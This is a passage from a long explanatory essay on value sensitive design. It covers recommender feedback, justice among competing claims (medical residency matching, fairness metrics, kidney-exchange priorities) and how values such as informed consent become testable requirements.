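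A feed is harder to justify when other people have chosen its goals, as in the experiment on political hostility. Participants had agreed to take part, but a platform might impose such a feed on everyone, and its users might like it slightly less. The platform could not then claim to be acting for their own good. It would face a conflict between values, and would have to argue that the benefit to society outweighed the loss to its users.

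### Asking later, changing defaults and giving controls

The most direct way to find out whether something was worthwhile is to ask afterwards. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, puts a one-click question at the bottom of some videos to ask whether the viewer is satisfied. The question appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so that people have something to judge (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*).

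The difficulty is that few people answer. The company shows the question on only about 0.5 per cent of views, because it interrupts people, and fewer than 2 per cent of those asked click on it. If video A were shown 100,000 times and viewed 30,000 times, those rates would produce 150 questions and at most three answers. Video B would get at most two answers. Li and colleagues therefore train a separate part of the ranking model on the answers, so that the far more numerous clicks do not outweigh them.

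Kuaishou also asks users while the video is still playing, so their answers report immediate experience. Asking the next day would bring the answers closer to a considered judgement, but would probably get even fewer replies.

Defaults affect even people who never answer a question or open a settings page. Browsers in 1999 accepted every cookie unless the user intervened, and a video site that plays the next clip automatically works in much the same way. A team could turn autoplay off by default and let people turn it on. This approach suits cases where most people would approve of the default on reflection and can easily change it. It is less useful where people differ widely. OpenAI, which had 500 million weekly users at the time of the flattering update, acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit them all and promised to offer several.

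Controls let people decide for themselves, but few people use them. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, concluded from earlier research that people rarely discover these controls and tend to forget them when they do. Their tool asks people for their preferences while they watch YouTube Shorts. For example, if someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, the tool offers to show fewer gaming clips.

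In a ten-day trial, people with these prompts adjusted their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for people who had to remember to do it themselves. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49.3 per cent of feeds with prompts and 20.3 per cent of feeds without them. Only 15 people took part, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the difference in use is large and fits the earlier research. A team that offers a control should therefore prompt people to use it when they might want it.

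A recommender system may also learn from people's reactions to any of these measures. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The recommender learned from users' responses and changed what it showed them, which made the platform more engaging after the campaign ended. A team that adds prompts or changes a default should keep measuring the effects for months and decide beforehand whether the ranking model may train on the responses.

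## Designing for justice among people with competing claims

In 1996 Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published *Bias in Computer Systems*, which became the first chapter of the 1997 volume that Friedman edited. They examined 17 systems from fields such as banking, medicine and law, and called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. By this definition, a program that loses files at random is faulty but not biased. Nor is a program biased if it refuses loans to people who have repeatedly failed to repay earlier ones, because it discriminates on reasonable grounds.

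Friedman and Nissenbaum divided bias into three kinds by source. Pre-existing bias comes from institutions and attitudes that existed before the system. For example, researchers at Imperial College London turned the British Nationality Act of 1981 into a program that determined whether someone was a British citizen. The Act treated a man as the father of his legitimate children only, so a child could not inherit citizenship from an unmarried British father. The program followed the Act and reached the same result.

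Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology and from how designers deal with them. In the 1980s many American travel agents booked flights through Sabre, owned by American Airlines, or Apollo, owned by United. A screen had room for only a few flights, and agents mostly booked from the first screen, so the order of the flights mattered. The ranking favoured journeys on a single airline, which hurt foreign airlines because they flew few routes inside the United States and often had to share a journey with an American partner.

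Emergent bias appears only when people use a system in circumstances its designers did not expect. For example, the system that assigns American medical graduates to their first hospital jobs dates from the early 1950s, when few women studied medicine. As more women qualified, more graduates married each other and needed two jobs in the same city. The system served these couples badly because it was built to place applicants individually.

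According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, research on algorithmic bias had become a field of its own by the late 1990s. The three categories remain useful because they help a team identify who can remove a bias. Programmers could reorder a list of flights, but only Parliament could change the rule about fathers. However, the categories do not explain what makes a system's treatment of people unfair. The assignment of medical graduates shows that this can be hard to settle even when everyone's preferences are known.

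### Two answers to one matching problem

Each year the National Resident Matching Program fills about 20,000 jobs for new doctors in the United States. Applicants rank the hospital programmes that interviewed them, the programmes rank the applicants, and a computer assigns applicants to jobs. The organisers want a stable matching, in which no applicant and programme would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Stability has practical value, since most of the procedures with unstable results that some British regions tried failed, as Roth and Peranson (1997) report in *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm*.

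Suppose there are two students and two hospitals, and each hospital has one job.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Student A | Hospital X | Hospital Y |
| Student B | Hospital Y | Hospital X |
| Hospital X | Student B | Student A |
| Hospital Y | Student A | Student B |

This problem has two stable matchings. If A goes to X and B goes to Y, both students have their first choice, so neither has a reason to leave. If A goes to Y and B goes to X, both hospitals have their first choice, so neither would agree to a change.

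The result depends on who makes the offers. If the students apply, A applies to X and B applies to Y. Each hospital holds the only application it has received, so both students get their preferred jobs. If the hospitals make the offers, X approaches B, Y approaches A, and both hospitals get the student they wanted most. Either way, two participants get their first choice and two get their second, and nothing in the lists makes one result fairer than the other.

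The procedure also affects who can safely be honest. When the hospitals make the offers, A can do better by leaving Y off the list. A then rejects Y, Y makes an offer to B, B accepts it and rejects X, and X makes an offer to A. But if X had been unwilling to hire A, A would have ended up without a job. In a simple market where applicants make the offers, no applicant can gain by submitting a false list.

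### Changing who proposes

The matching program's old algorithm worked mostly by having hospitals make the offers. In the mid-1990s many students began to believe that it worked against them, and groups including the American Medical Student Association campaigned for a change. The program's board commissioned a new algorithm from the economist Alvin Roth and from Elliott Peranson, of a company that runs such matches. Roth and Peranson describe in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* how they built an algorithm in which applicants make the offers and compared it with the old one, using the lists that applicants and hospitals had submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996.

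The change affected between 14 and 21 applicants a year, fewer than one in a thousand. Over the five years, 65 applicants would have got a job they preferred and 26 a job they liked less. In a simple market no applicant would have done worse, but real applicants may need linked jobs. For example, someone who moves up to a first choice may also need a preliminary year elsewhere, and may take that place from another applicant.

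The difference was small because applicants can attend only a limited number of interviews. Roth and Peranson simulated markets with unrelated preferences, so hospitals did not all want the same people. With more than 10,000 applicants who each ranked 15 programmes, the two procedures still gave different jobs to fewer than 0.1 per cent of them. This result also counters the suspicion that applicants had already adjusted their real lists strategically, which would have hidden a larger bias.

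The critics were therefore right about the direction of the bias, but it affected very few people. Roth and Peranson caution that a few people may still gain or lose a lot. Some in the debate argued that a hospital may see little difference between its seventh and seventeenth candidates, while an applicant knows very well whether she would rather live in Seattle or Miami. The board adopted the new algorithm unanimously, and the program first used it in March 1998. *How It Works*, a guide from Peranson's company, National Matching Services, still gives the figure of 0.1 per cent.

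The argument about Seattle and Miami compares how much each side stands to lose, which a ranked list cannot show. Several philosophers have argued that a team could not measure this by asking people how strongly they want something.

### Urgent claims and strong desires

In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) distinguished two kinds of standard for comparing people's gains and losses. A subjective standard relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and an objective standard does not. Scanlon pointed out that most theories of justice need some such standard, because nobody can judge whether shares are equal without a way to measure them.

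Scanlon's best-known example is a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. He still has a weaker claim on strangers for help building it than he would have for help getting food. Scanlon concluded that people seem to judge claims by their urgency, meaning how important the interest is by a standard others can share, rather than by how much the person cares.

Bruenig (2013), in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, rejects the argument as used in a debate over whether governments should give poor people goods or money. But a person may have a claim to help because he needs food and still be entitled to receive that help as cash. Scanlon's example concerns how strong the claim is and doesn't settle whether others may control how the man spends what he gets.

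The distinction matters when a design team decides what to build first. Suppose 900 users of an online benefits form ask for a darker colour scheme, while 12 blind claimants cannot complete the form at all. A vote would put the colour scheme first, and so might a survey that added up how strongly people wanted each change. Ranking by urgency would put the blind claimants first, because they may lose the money they live on.

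Ronald Dworkin argued in *What Is Equality?* (1981) that if a society tried to make everyone equally satisfied, someone who deliberately cultivated an expensive taste would be entitled to more money than neighbours with cheap tastes. He thought this was unfair to the neighbours, and that people should take responsibility for their tastes within a fair share of resources. G. A. Cohen objected that people do not choose many of their expensive tastes and cannot easily lose them. His objection makes it harder to distinguish needs from tastes, but a blind claimant's need for a usable form is still a need.

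Dworkin had also argued, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), that a government should not count external preferences when it decides who gets what. A personal preference is about what someone will have or do, whereas an external preference is about what other people should have. If a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, some residents who never swim may want the pool because they admire athletes. Counting their preference gives the swimmers extra weight because other people approve of them. Similarly, if a housing agency let tenants' prejudices about their neighbours' ethnicity influence who got a flat, an unpopular family's chances would depend on how much other people disliked it.

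### Primary goods in computer systems

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls proposed an objective standard, comparing people by their shares of primary goods, the things any rational person would want whatever else they wanted. The primary goods that society distributes include rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. Rawls held that everyone should have the same basic liberties. He considered social and economic inequalities just only if they benefit the worst-off most and attach to positions that everyone has a fair chance to obtain.

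In *The Politics of Computer Systems and the Ethics of Design*, Brey (1998) applied this theory to computers, arguing that access to computer systems was fast becoming a primary good because people increasingly needed it to carry out their plans. He sorted biases by their effects, rather than by their causes as Friedman and Nissenbaum had. Some systems exclude certain users altogether, others require more time or effort from them or expose them to more risk, and others give them less useful information. For example, an investment program might work well for wealthy people but give poor advice about small sums.

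Brey's test for injustice has two conditions. The system must leave some users with significantly smaller gains, or larger losses, in primary goods than other users, and those users must be unable to switch to an alternative without a significant sacrifice. The blind claimants meet the first condition because they cannot use the form to apply for income. The form is unjust if they must instead travel to an office and lose a day's pay, but only inconvenient if they can apply just as quickly by telephone. An online record shop with no category for rhythm and blues is not unjust, because the customers it disadvantages lose little and can shop elsewhere.

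Brey also counts injustice to indirect stakeholders, such as the applicants whom biased loan software marks down.

A design can be harmful without being unjust in Brey's sense. Office software that lets managers count each worker's keystrokes may harm everyone who uses it, without favouring one worker over another. Brey covers such cases with a separate principle of autonomy, under which designers should provide as many primary goods as they reasonably can. Without this principle, a team could make a system fair by making it equally bad for everyone.

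Amartya Sen argued against Rawls that people need different amounts of the same goods to live equally well. If a company gives a blind employee and a sighted employee identical laptops, they have equal resources, but the blind employee may be unable to work. Brey's test partly avoids this problem because it compares what people gain from using a system, not just whether they have it. A team must still judge how large a difference is significant and how to weigh a loss of privacy against a loss of income.

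When a system fails the test, Brey says society must change either the system or its surroundings. The benefits agency could repair the form or improve its telephone service. Brey wants a democratic process to decide who is responsible for such changes, because clients, managers and regulators, as well as engineers, shape a design.

### The utilitarian reply

Utilitarians hold that the right choice is the one that produces the most total welfare, and many accept that feeding hungry people should come before building monuments. A meal usually does more for a starving person than a monument does for a believer, however insistently the believer asks for it. On this view, urgency is a rough guide to how much good a resource will do. Utilitarians can also explain why nobody should subsidise expensive tastes. The same money would usually produce more welfare for someone with cheaper tastes, and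 the subsidy would encourage people to acquire expensive ones.

Some utilitarians also exclude certain preferences. John Harsanyi refused to count preferences based on sadism, envy and resentment. Scanlon conceded that the reasons for using an objective standard seemed inconclusive and possibly circular. If people call an interest urgent because justice requires others to meet it, they cannot use its urgency to show what justice requires.

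This is a strong reply to the view that utilitarians must obey opinion polls, but it is less convincing where many people would each gain a little at one person's expense. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagines a technician, Jones, who is trapped in a television transmitter and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If enough people are watching, their combined enjoyment could outweigh his pain in a utilitarian calculation, but most people would think it wrong to leave him there. Scanlon would compare Jones's claim with each viewer's, and no viewer's claim is nearly as strong.

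Software can reach millions of users, so a very small benefit to each can add up to a large total. The 900 people who want a darker colour scheme could as easily be nine million. A team that adds up benefits should therefore also report the largest loss to any one group.

### Fairness measures that conflict

A team that agrees to treat two groups equally still has to choose what to equalise. Suppose a program screens 3,000 benefit claims from each of two groups for fraud. Half of the first group's claims and a fifth of the second group's are fraudulent. These shares, called base rates, are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.

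The team makes the program equally accurate for both groups in two respects. In each group, 60 per cent of the claims it flags are fraudulent (a precision of 0.6), and it fails to flag 30 per cent of the fraudulent claims (a miss rate of 0.3).

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,500 | 600 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 1,050 | 420 |
| Honest claims | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| Honest claims flagged | 700 | 280 |
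| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Miss rate | 30% | 30% |
| Share of honest claims flagged | 47% | 12% |

An honest claimant in the first group is about four times as likely to come under suspicion as an honest claimant in the second. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the relationship in 2017. If b is the base rate, p the precision and m the miss rate, then:

share of honest claims flagged = (b ÷ (1 − b)) × ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (1 − m)

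For the first group this is 1 × 0.667 × 0.7, or about 0.47, and for the second it is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.7, or about 0.12. Precision and miss rate are the same for both groups, so the results differ only because the base rates do. Better programming cannot remove the difference unless it stops the program from ever flagging an honest claim.

The team could instead make the program flag 20 per cent of honest claims in each group and keep the miss rate at 30 per cent. It would then flag 300 honest claims in the first group and 480 in the second. Precision would rise to 78 per cent in the first group but fall to 47 per cent in the second, where most flagged claimants would be honest. Officials would therefore be wrong to treat a flag as equally reliable in both groups.

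This conflict was behind a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will commit further crimes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. COMPAS's developer replied that a high rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true, because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

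A team can compare how each kind of mistake affects people when choosing a measure, since mathematics cannot settle the choice. If a flag stops a payment, an honest claimant may be unable to pay the rent, while a missed fraud costs the agency money. This is a reason to prioritise reducing and equalising false suspicion. The agency could also keep paying people while it investigates, which would make every false flag less harmful. The team should also check the base rates. If investigators have always examined one group more closely, they will have found more fraud in it, and the program will reproduce that pre-existing bias.

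### Who should get a kidney

Designers can ask the public to set priorities instead of choosing a principle themselves. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried this for kidney exchanges in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. Kidney exchanges help patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. Two such patients can sometimes swap donors, and larger groups can arrange longer cycles. An algorithm looks for the combination of exchanges that allows the most transplants.

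Sometimes several combinations of swaps allow the same number of transplants. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap donors with either of the others but not with both, so one of the type B patients must wait. In the standard algorithm, technical details of the software determine which one waits.

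Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people which patient characteristics an allocation policy morally ought and ought not to take into account. Eighty said age should count, though the question had given age as an example. Fifty-three named behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use, and 44 named general health. Only 18 mentioned whether a patient had dependants.

The researchers used the three most popular characteristics to create eight imaginary patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, drank alcohol rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and had either no other major illness or skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people compared every pair and chose who should get the kidney. They chose the otherwise healthy, young, light drinker in 94 per cent of that patient's comparisons and the old, heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4 per cent.

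To turn the choices into priorities, the researchers gave each patient profile a score using the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that someone chooses patient i over patient j is:

P(i over j) = score of i ÷ (score of i + score of j)

The best-liked profile scored 1, and the same profile with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the model predicts that people will choose the healthier patient about 81 per cent of the time. The score reflects how many people would choose her, and most of them might think the decision very close, so it doesn't show that her life is four times as important. Freedman and colleagues recognised this problem and used the scores only to break ties between combinations with the same number of transplants.

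Even so, the scores made a large difference in simulations of five years of exchanges. The standard algorithm found a match for about 62 per cent of patients in every profile. When the algorithm used the public's priorities, the highest-ranked patients got a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked. Nearly all the effect fell on pairs who were already hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. The results hardly changed when the researchers kept the same order but made the gaps between scores tiny, so the public's ranking mattered far more than the exact scores.

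Freedman and colleagues present the project as a demonstration and advise against using these weights for real patients. They recruited participants through an online work platform, and a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors and doctors. Dworkin's argument raises a further difficulty, because participants were deciding what other people should get. The researchers asked participants what was morally right rather than what they would like, which gives some protection against prejudice. But the method counts answers regardless of the reasons behind them. One participant may have ranked heavy drinkers lower because of a belief about their medical prospects, and another out of contempt.

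### Judgements that change

Public priorities also carry less authority if people's answers change from one week to the next. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested how stable such answers are by asking people to choose between pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated some pairs, changing the order of the patients and their details. In the larger of two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants gave their usual answer more than 99 per cent of the time when nearly everybody agreed about the pair. On three controversial pairs, they departed from it 12 to 14 per cent of the time. Only five participants were perfectly consistent.

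Carelessness does not seem to explain this inconsistency. Participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice than over those that matched it. They were also less consistent when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients similar priority.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to the same case between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. They found that some people came to rely more heavily on the characteristic they considered most important, while others kept using many characteristics but changed how much each one counted. When the researchers trained models to predict people's answers,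 the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

A system should ignore a changed answer if the change comes from tiredness, but if it comes from further thought, the later answer is probably better. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone cannot show which has happened. Someone who starts to consider only a patient's expected years of life may have reached a settled view or may just want to finish the survey.

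For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people and asked them to explain their decisions about kidney patients. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six lacked confidence in their judgements. Half used rules that a simple weighted sum would miss, such as counting a characteristic only above a certain threshold. Thirteen thought that AI might be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

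Public consultation may still be useful despite these findings. Boerstler and colleagues measured changes in individuals' answers, and the average across many people may be much steadier. People were also very consistent in the clear cases. Their judgements could therefore support a few broad priorities, provided those priorities can also be defended as fair. They are a poor basis for fine distinctions between patients whom the same person might rank differently from one day to the next.

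An exchange could settle such close cases by lottery. The philosopher John Broome argued in *Fairness* (1990) that when people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided, a lottery at least gives each of them an equal chance. If ties are instead settled by an accident of the software, such as always selecting the pair that registered first or has the lower record number, some patients will lose every tie for a reason that nobody chose or could defend.

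## Turning a value into requirements that can be tested

A lottery among tied kidney patients is easy to test because each patient should win about equally often over many runs. But a programmer told only to make the exchange fair cannot test anything until someone decides what fairness requires. Value sensitive design began without a concrete procedure for this step, as Maocheia-Ricci and Law (2026) point out in *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies*. In 2013, the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed one, which he calls a values hierarchy.

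### Values, norms and requirements

The hierarchy has three levels. The top level is a value, such as animal welfare. The middle level consists of norms, which are statements of what it takes to serve the value in a particular setting. The bottom level consists of requirements that a designer can implement and check.

*From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (Delft Design for Values Institute, 2018) describes one of van de Poel's examples, housing for laying hens. The norms include enough living space and a nest to lay in. Enough living space is then specified as two requirements that an inspector can measure, at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65 per cent of the area.

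A team can check a hierarchy in both directions. Working down, it asks whether each norm is an appropriate response to the value and whether the norms together are sufficient. Norms for space and nests are not sufficient for welfare, because a cage could provide both and still injure the birds.

Working up from requirements to values, the team asks what each requirement is for. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, list four possible answers. The lower item may be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, something that makes it possible, or the removal of an obstacle to it. For example, requiring the home monitor to delete its video after 24 hours removes an obstacle to privacy, because relatives cannot look through old recordings. If nobody can say what a question on a benefits form is for, the agency should drop the question.

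Neither check is a proof, since people can accept a value but reject the norms a team draws from it. Whether they accept those norms depends largely on what they take the value to mean. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) shows this by applying three conceptions of privacy to a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a time. If it means control, the app needs a screen where users can decide who sees which data, and a database that records their decisions. If it means that information should flow only where people find it appropriate, such as to a doctor but not an employer, the designers must establish those norms beforehand and build them in. An app that passes on whatever its users agree to share could pass a test of control but fail a test of secrecy.

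Choosing the number in a requirement also involves judgement. The earlier minimum of 450 square centimetres for each caged hen is about three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. A European directive of 1999 required at least 750 from 2012. Legislators were still trying to protect the hens' welfare, but they had changed their minds about how much space that required.

When van de Poel lectured on the hens in 2018, someone in the audience asked whether designers who cared about animal welfare should be designing battery cages at all. He agreed that the question was morally important but said his approach did not cover it. Nielsen's benefit-fraud program raises the same difficulty, because a hierarchy can help a team ask intrusive questions more considerately without leading it to consider whether to ask them.

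The hierarchy also helps locate disagreements. Van de Poel suggested asking stakeholders for their own versions to see whether they differ over the meaning of a value, a norm or a figure. *Organizing a Collaborative Development of Technological Design Requirements Using a Constructive Dialogue* describes a workshop on automated vehicles where participants worked out norms together on a large sheet of paper for this purpose.

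### From informed consent to a browser sidebar

The cookie project that Friedman and Felten began in 1999 predates van de Poel's hierarchy but fits it well. The value is informed consent, and the team's five criteria (disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement) act as norms. Lecture slides from the University of Washington, *Cookies, Web Browsers, and Informed Consent Online* (2001), make them more specific. If a site collects information, disclosure includes who will see it, how long the site will keep it and how the site will protect the person's identity. Consent may not be voluntary if a person has only one reasonable way to get a service they need, and a child may not be competent to give it. The team took its model from research on human subjects, where agreement is ongoing, so people can withdraw later.

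The team used these criteria to judge each version of the two main browsers. Netscape 1.1, released in April 1995, accepted cookies without telling users and had no setting to stop them. By the summer of 1996 users could decline cookies one at a time, and a year later they could turn them off altogether. *Cookies and web browser design* (Millett, Friedman and Felten, 2001) identifies six problems that remained. The table matches each problem with the criterion it most clearly violates.

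| Problem | Criterion | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The browser does not explain what a cookie is for or how it might help or harm the user | Disclosure | Add fields for purpose, benefits and risks |
| The settings are at least three menus deep | Agreement | Put them near the top, under a heading such as "Privacy and Security" |
| Internet Explorer users must decline third-party cookies one by one | Agreement | Offer one clearly labelled option to decline them all |
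| Users cannot control how long a cookie lasts | Agreement | Let users delete it or change its expiry date |
| A new browser accepts every cookie | Disclosure and agreement | Find a default that protects consent without constant questions |
| The browser gives no alert when a site wants to use a cookie it has already stored | Disclosure | None |

A tester could check the second and third remedies in a minute. The first is harder to check, because a site could fill in the "risks" field with something useless. The fifth is still closer to a norm than a requirement, and the team thought novices and experts would probably need different solutions. For the sixth, the slides have only three question marks. The browser could not provide some remedies, and the team concluded that it is much easier to design for a value from the start than to add it later.

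None of the six problems is directly about comprehension or competence. To test comprehension, a team would have to question users. It might require, for example, that eight out of ten first-time users can name the company that will receive their data. That threshold is as much a judgement as the 450 square centimetres. Competence is even harder to test, because a browser cannot detect whether a child is at the keyboard.

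The redesigned Mozilla browser met several of the criteria with a sidebar, where users could see cookies arrive without stopping what they were doing and click on any entry to learn about that cookie and manage it. Evaluations of early versions led to the sixth criterion, minimal distraction, so testing at the bottom of the hierarchy changed the norms in the middle. The new norm is in tension with disclosure, since the easiest way to inform people is to interrupt them, and the sidebar was a way to serve both.

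The sidebar also had a weakness not mentioned in the six criteria. According to Friedman and colleagues, it showed third-party cookies in red and all others in green, colours that some colour-blind users could not have told apart.

### Consent banners

Mozilla's sidebar put the choice in the browser, whereas a 2009 amendment to the EU's ePrivacy Directive required websites to get consent before storing cookies that were not strictly necessary. The General Data Protection Regulation set a stricter standard for consent from 2018. Each website therefore asked visitors for consent separately, and many earned money when visitors agreed.

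In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that only 11.8 per cent of 680 British websites using the most popular consent tools met the minimum conditions that the researchers derived from European law. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first page raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The experiment was small, but a change of that size suggests that many clicks on "accept" reflect the layout rather than a decision about privacy.

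A column in Communications of the ACM describes people clicking whatever gets rid of a website's consent banner fastest, "providing consent that is anything but informed". Friedman's team had predicted this in its account of minimal distraction. The websites had added a button for agreement but did not meet the other criteria for informed consent.

Consent banners can be improved. In *Okay, whatever*, Habib, Li and colleagues (2022) had people shop on a prototype website with one of 12 consent designs and then answer a survey. The design that best met several objectives blocked the page until the visitor chose, showed the cookie options immediately, and left a button on the screen for changing the decision later. The button supports ongoing consent. But blocking the page is much more intrusive than a quiet sidebar, and a design that works well on one site may become unbearable when fifty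 sites use it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a remedy for this in its Digital Omnibus package. Article 88b would let people set their choices once in the browser, which would pass them to websites automatically. EU member states, acting through the Council, removed the article from their draft in June 2026. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) attributes the removal to intensive lobbying. In September, 19 digital rights groups asked for the article's return and wanted the browser's signals to be binding for each company and each purpose, according to *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026).

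The Council left the browser signal out of the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October 2026. The position would make a website wait four months after a refusal before asking again, and would allow some cookies without consent, including those that limit how often a person sees an advertisement (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). None of this is law yet. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027.

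The four-month rule turns minimal distraction into a requirement that a regulator can test. It does less for users, because it limits only how often each website can ask, and the total number of requests wears people down. Someone who refuses cookies on fifty websites could still face 150 requests a year.

### A standard for engineers

In 2021 the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published IEEE 7000-2021, a standard procedure for dealing with ethical concerns during design. The International Organization for Standardization adopted it the following year as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. Supporters of the standard call the practice based on it "value-based engineering".

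The team first studies the planned system's context, stakeholders and outside partners, and considers whether the project is legally, socially and ethically feasible. It then explores values by asking about benefits and harms, effects on character, and duties, and adds the perspective of the local culture. Bednar and Spiekermann tested these questions in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022). The team groups the answers by value and ranks the groups. Finally, it turns the ranked values into ethical value requirements and uses risk analysis to derive detailed system requirements from them.

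An ethical value requirement may concern the technology or the organisation. For the home monitor, one requirement might be that the resident decides who learns the identity of her visitors. The team then asks how this could fail. A daughter might log in with her mother's password and turn the reports on. To guard against this, the team could make the setting change only when someone confirms it on the device in the resident's home. A tester can try to change it from elsewhere, and the organisation can train its staff not to change it at a relative's request.

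Some researchers go further and write such requirements in formal logic. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) links each goal to a value and gives it a formal definition. One of its examples is consent to the monitoring of vital signs, which serves autonomy and applies whenever the user updates their monitoring profile. A simple rule of this kind could be:

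always (collecting vital signs → consent is in force)

Software can check this rule continuously, but only by looking for a record of consent, and a careless click leaves the same record as an informed decision.

*Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) also holds that values are given in advance of experience, like the principles of geometry, and are not just subjective preferences or cultural conventions. This would distinguish values from tastes, as Friedman wanted in 1997. However, engineers have no way to settle a dispute about dignity that is comparable to measuring an angle. A team can still follow the standard's steps without accepting this view of values.

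The City of Vienna announced in 2024 that it would apply the method to its online portal for residents. A training company used it when introducing new business software, and a European research project used it to assess cultured meat and seafood. In a white paper on AI in defence, the European Defence Agency has recommended it for the design of all systems. These examples show that organisations find the method usable, but not that it produces better systems, because none includes a comparison with teams working without it.

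The standard derives requirements from values much as van de Poel's hierarchy does, but it also covers the organisation around the designers. Managers must take part, and the team keeps a register of values that outsiders can inspect. One principle of value-based engineering is that a company should be willing to give up an investment if it cannot resolve the ethical concerns. This at least raises the question about the battery cage, which the hierarchy leaves out. The standard takes more work to follow, and a small team may prefer the hierarchy because it can be drawn on one sheet of paper.

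### Requirements from a law

Designers can also start from values that legislators have chosen. In *Designing Value-Based Platforms*, Stiehle, Funke and colleagues (2026) did this with the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates very large platforms such as Apple's iOS and Meta's Facebook. They coded the Act's 109 recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, for problems, intentions and values. They derived eight design strategies from these and confirmed that the strategies covered all the Act's obligations. They then read about 650 pages of compliance reports from Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking and Meta, and extracted 15 tactics the companies said they were using.

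The result resembles a values hierarchy. For example, the value of fair practice leads to the strategy of giving every service equal access to the platform, and that strategy leads to the tactic of letting people install apps from other stores. Another strategy, letting users change the defaults, leads to screens where they choose a browser or search engine.

The middle level of this hierarchy has legal authority, but the companies chose what to do at the bottom level. Apple, for instance, requires other firms to request access to features of its system and meet conditions. A team working upwards would have to ask whether this serves equal access or mainly preserves Apple's control. Stiehle and colleagues do not call the companies' tactics ideal, because there is too little research on which ones best satisfy the Act, and some investigations into compliance were still open.

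The Act also takes its idea of fairness from competition law and applies it to businesses that depend on a platform, so it would not help the blind claimants who cannot complete a benefits form. Van de Poel's method and the IEEE standard can start from the claimants' problem, but neither is legally binding.

### Leaving the interpretation to software

Web agents, programs in which a language model operates a browser on someone's behalf, could do some of this interpreting. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do it, using replicas of six websites, including Amazon, Yelp and Airbnb, and 14 tasks such as buying milk or booking a flight. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's Operator.

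Some instructions described the user, Sarah, as holding one of six broad values: universalism, frugality, convenience, conformity, tradition or innovation. Others gave her one of six concrete preferences: saving money, vegan products, luxury, self-service, healthy products or local businesses. The rest gave only the task. The analysis covers the 427 runs that reached the final page, about three-quarters of the total. Of these, 220 used instructions with a value, 152 with a preference and 55 with neither.

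Instructions that stated a value and instructions that stated a preference both changed what the agents chose. An agent given a value usually began by working out what it might mean on the page. For example, one reasoned that tradition called for a family-owned or long-established café, and searched the descriptions for signs of one. Agents given a preference more often went straight to a matching search term or filter and compared less before finishing.

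On six of the tasks, the researchers added badges for discounts, best sellers and popular choices. The table shows the average number of steps the agents took.

| Agent | Value, no badges | Value, badges | Preference, no badges | Preference, badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.9 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
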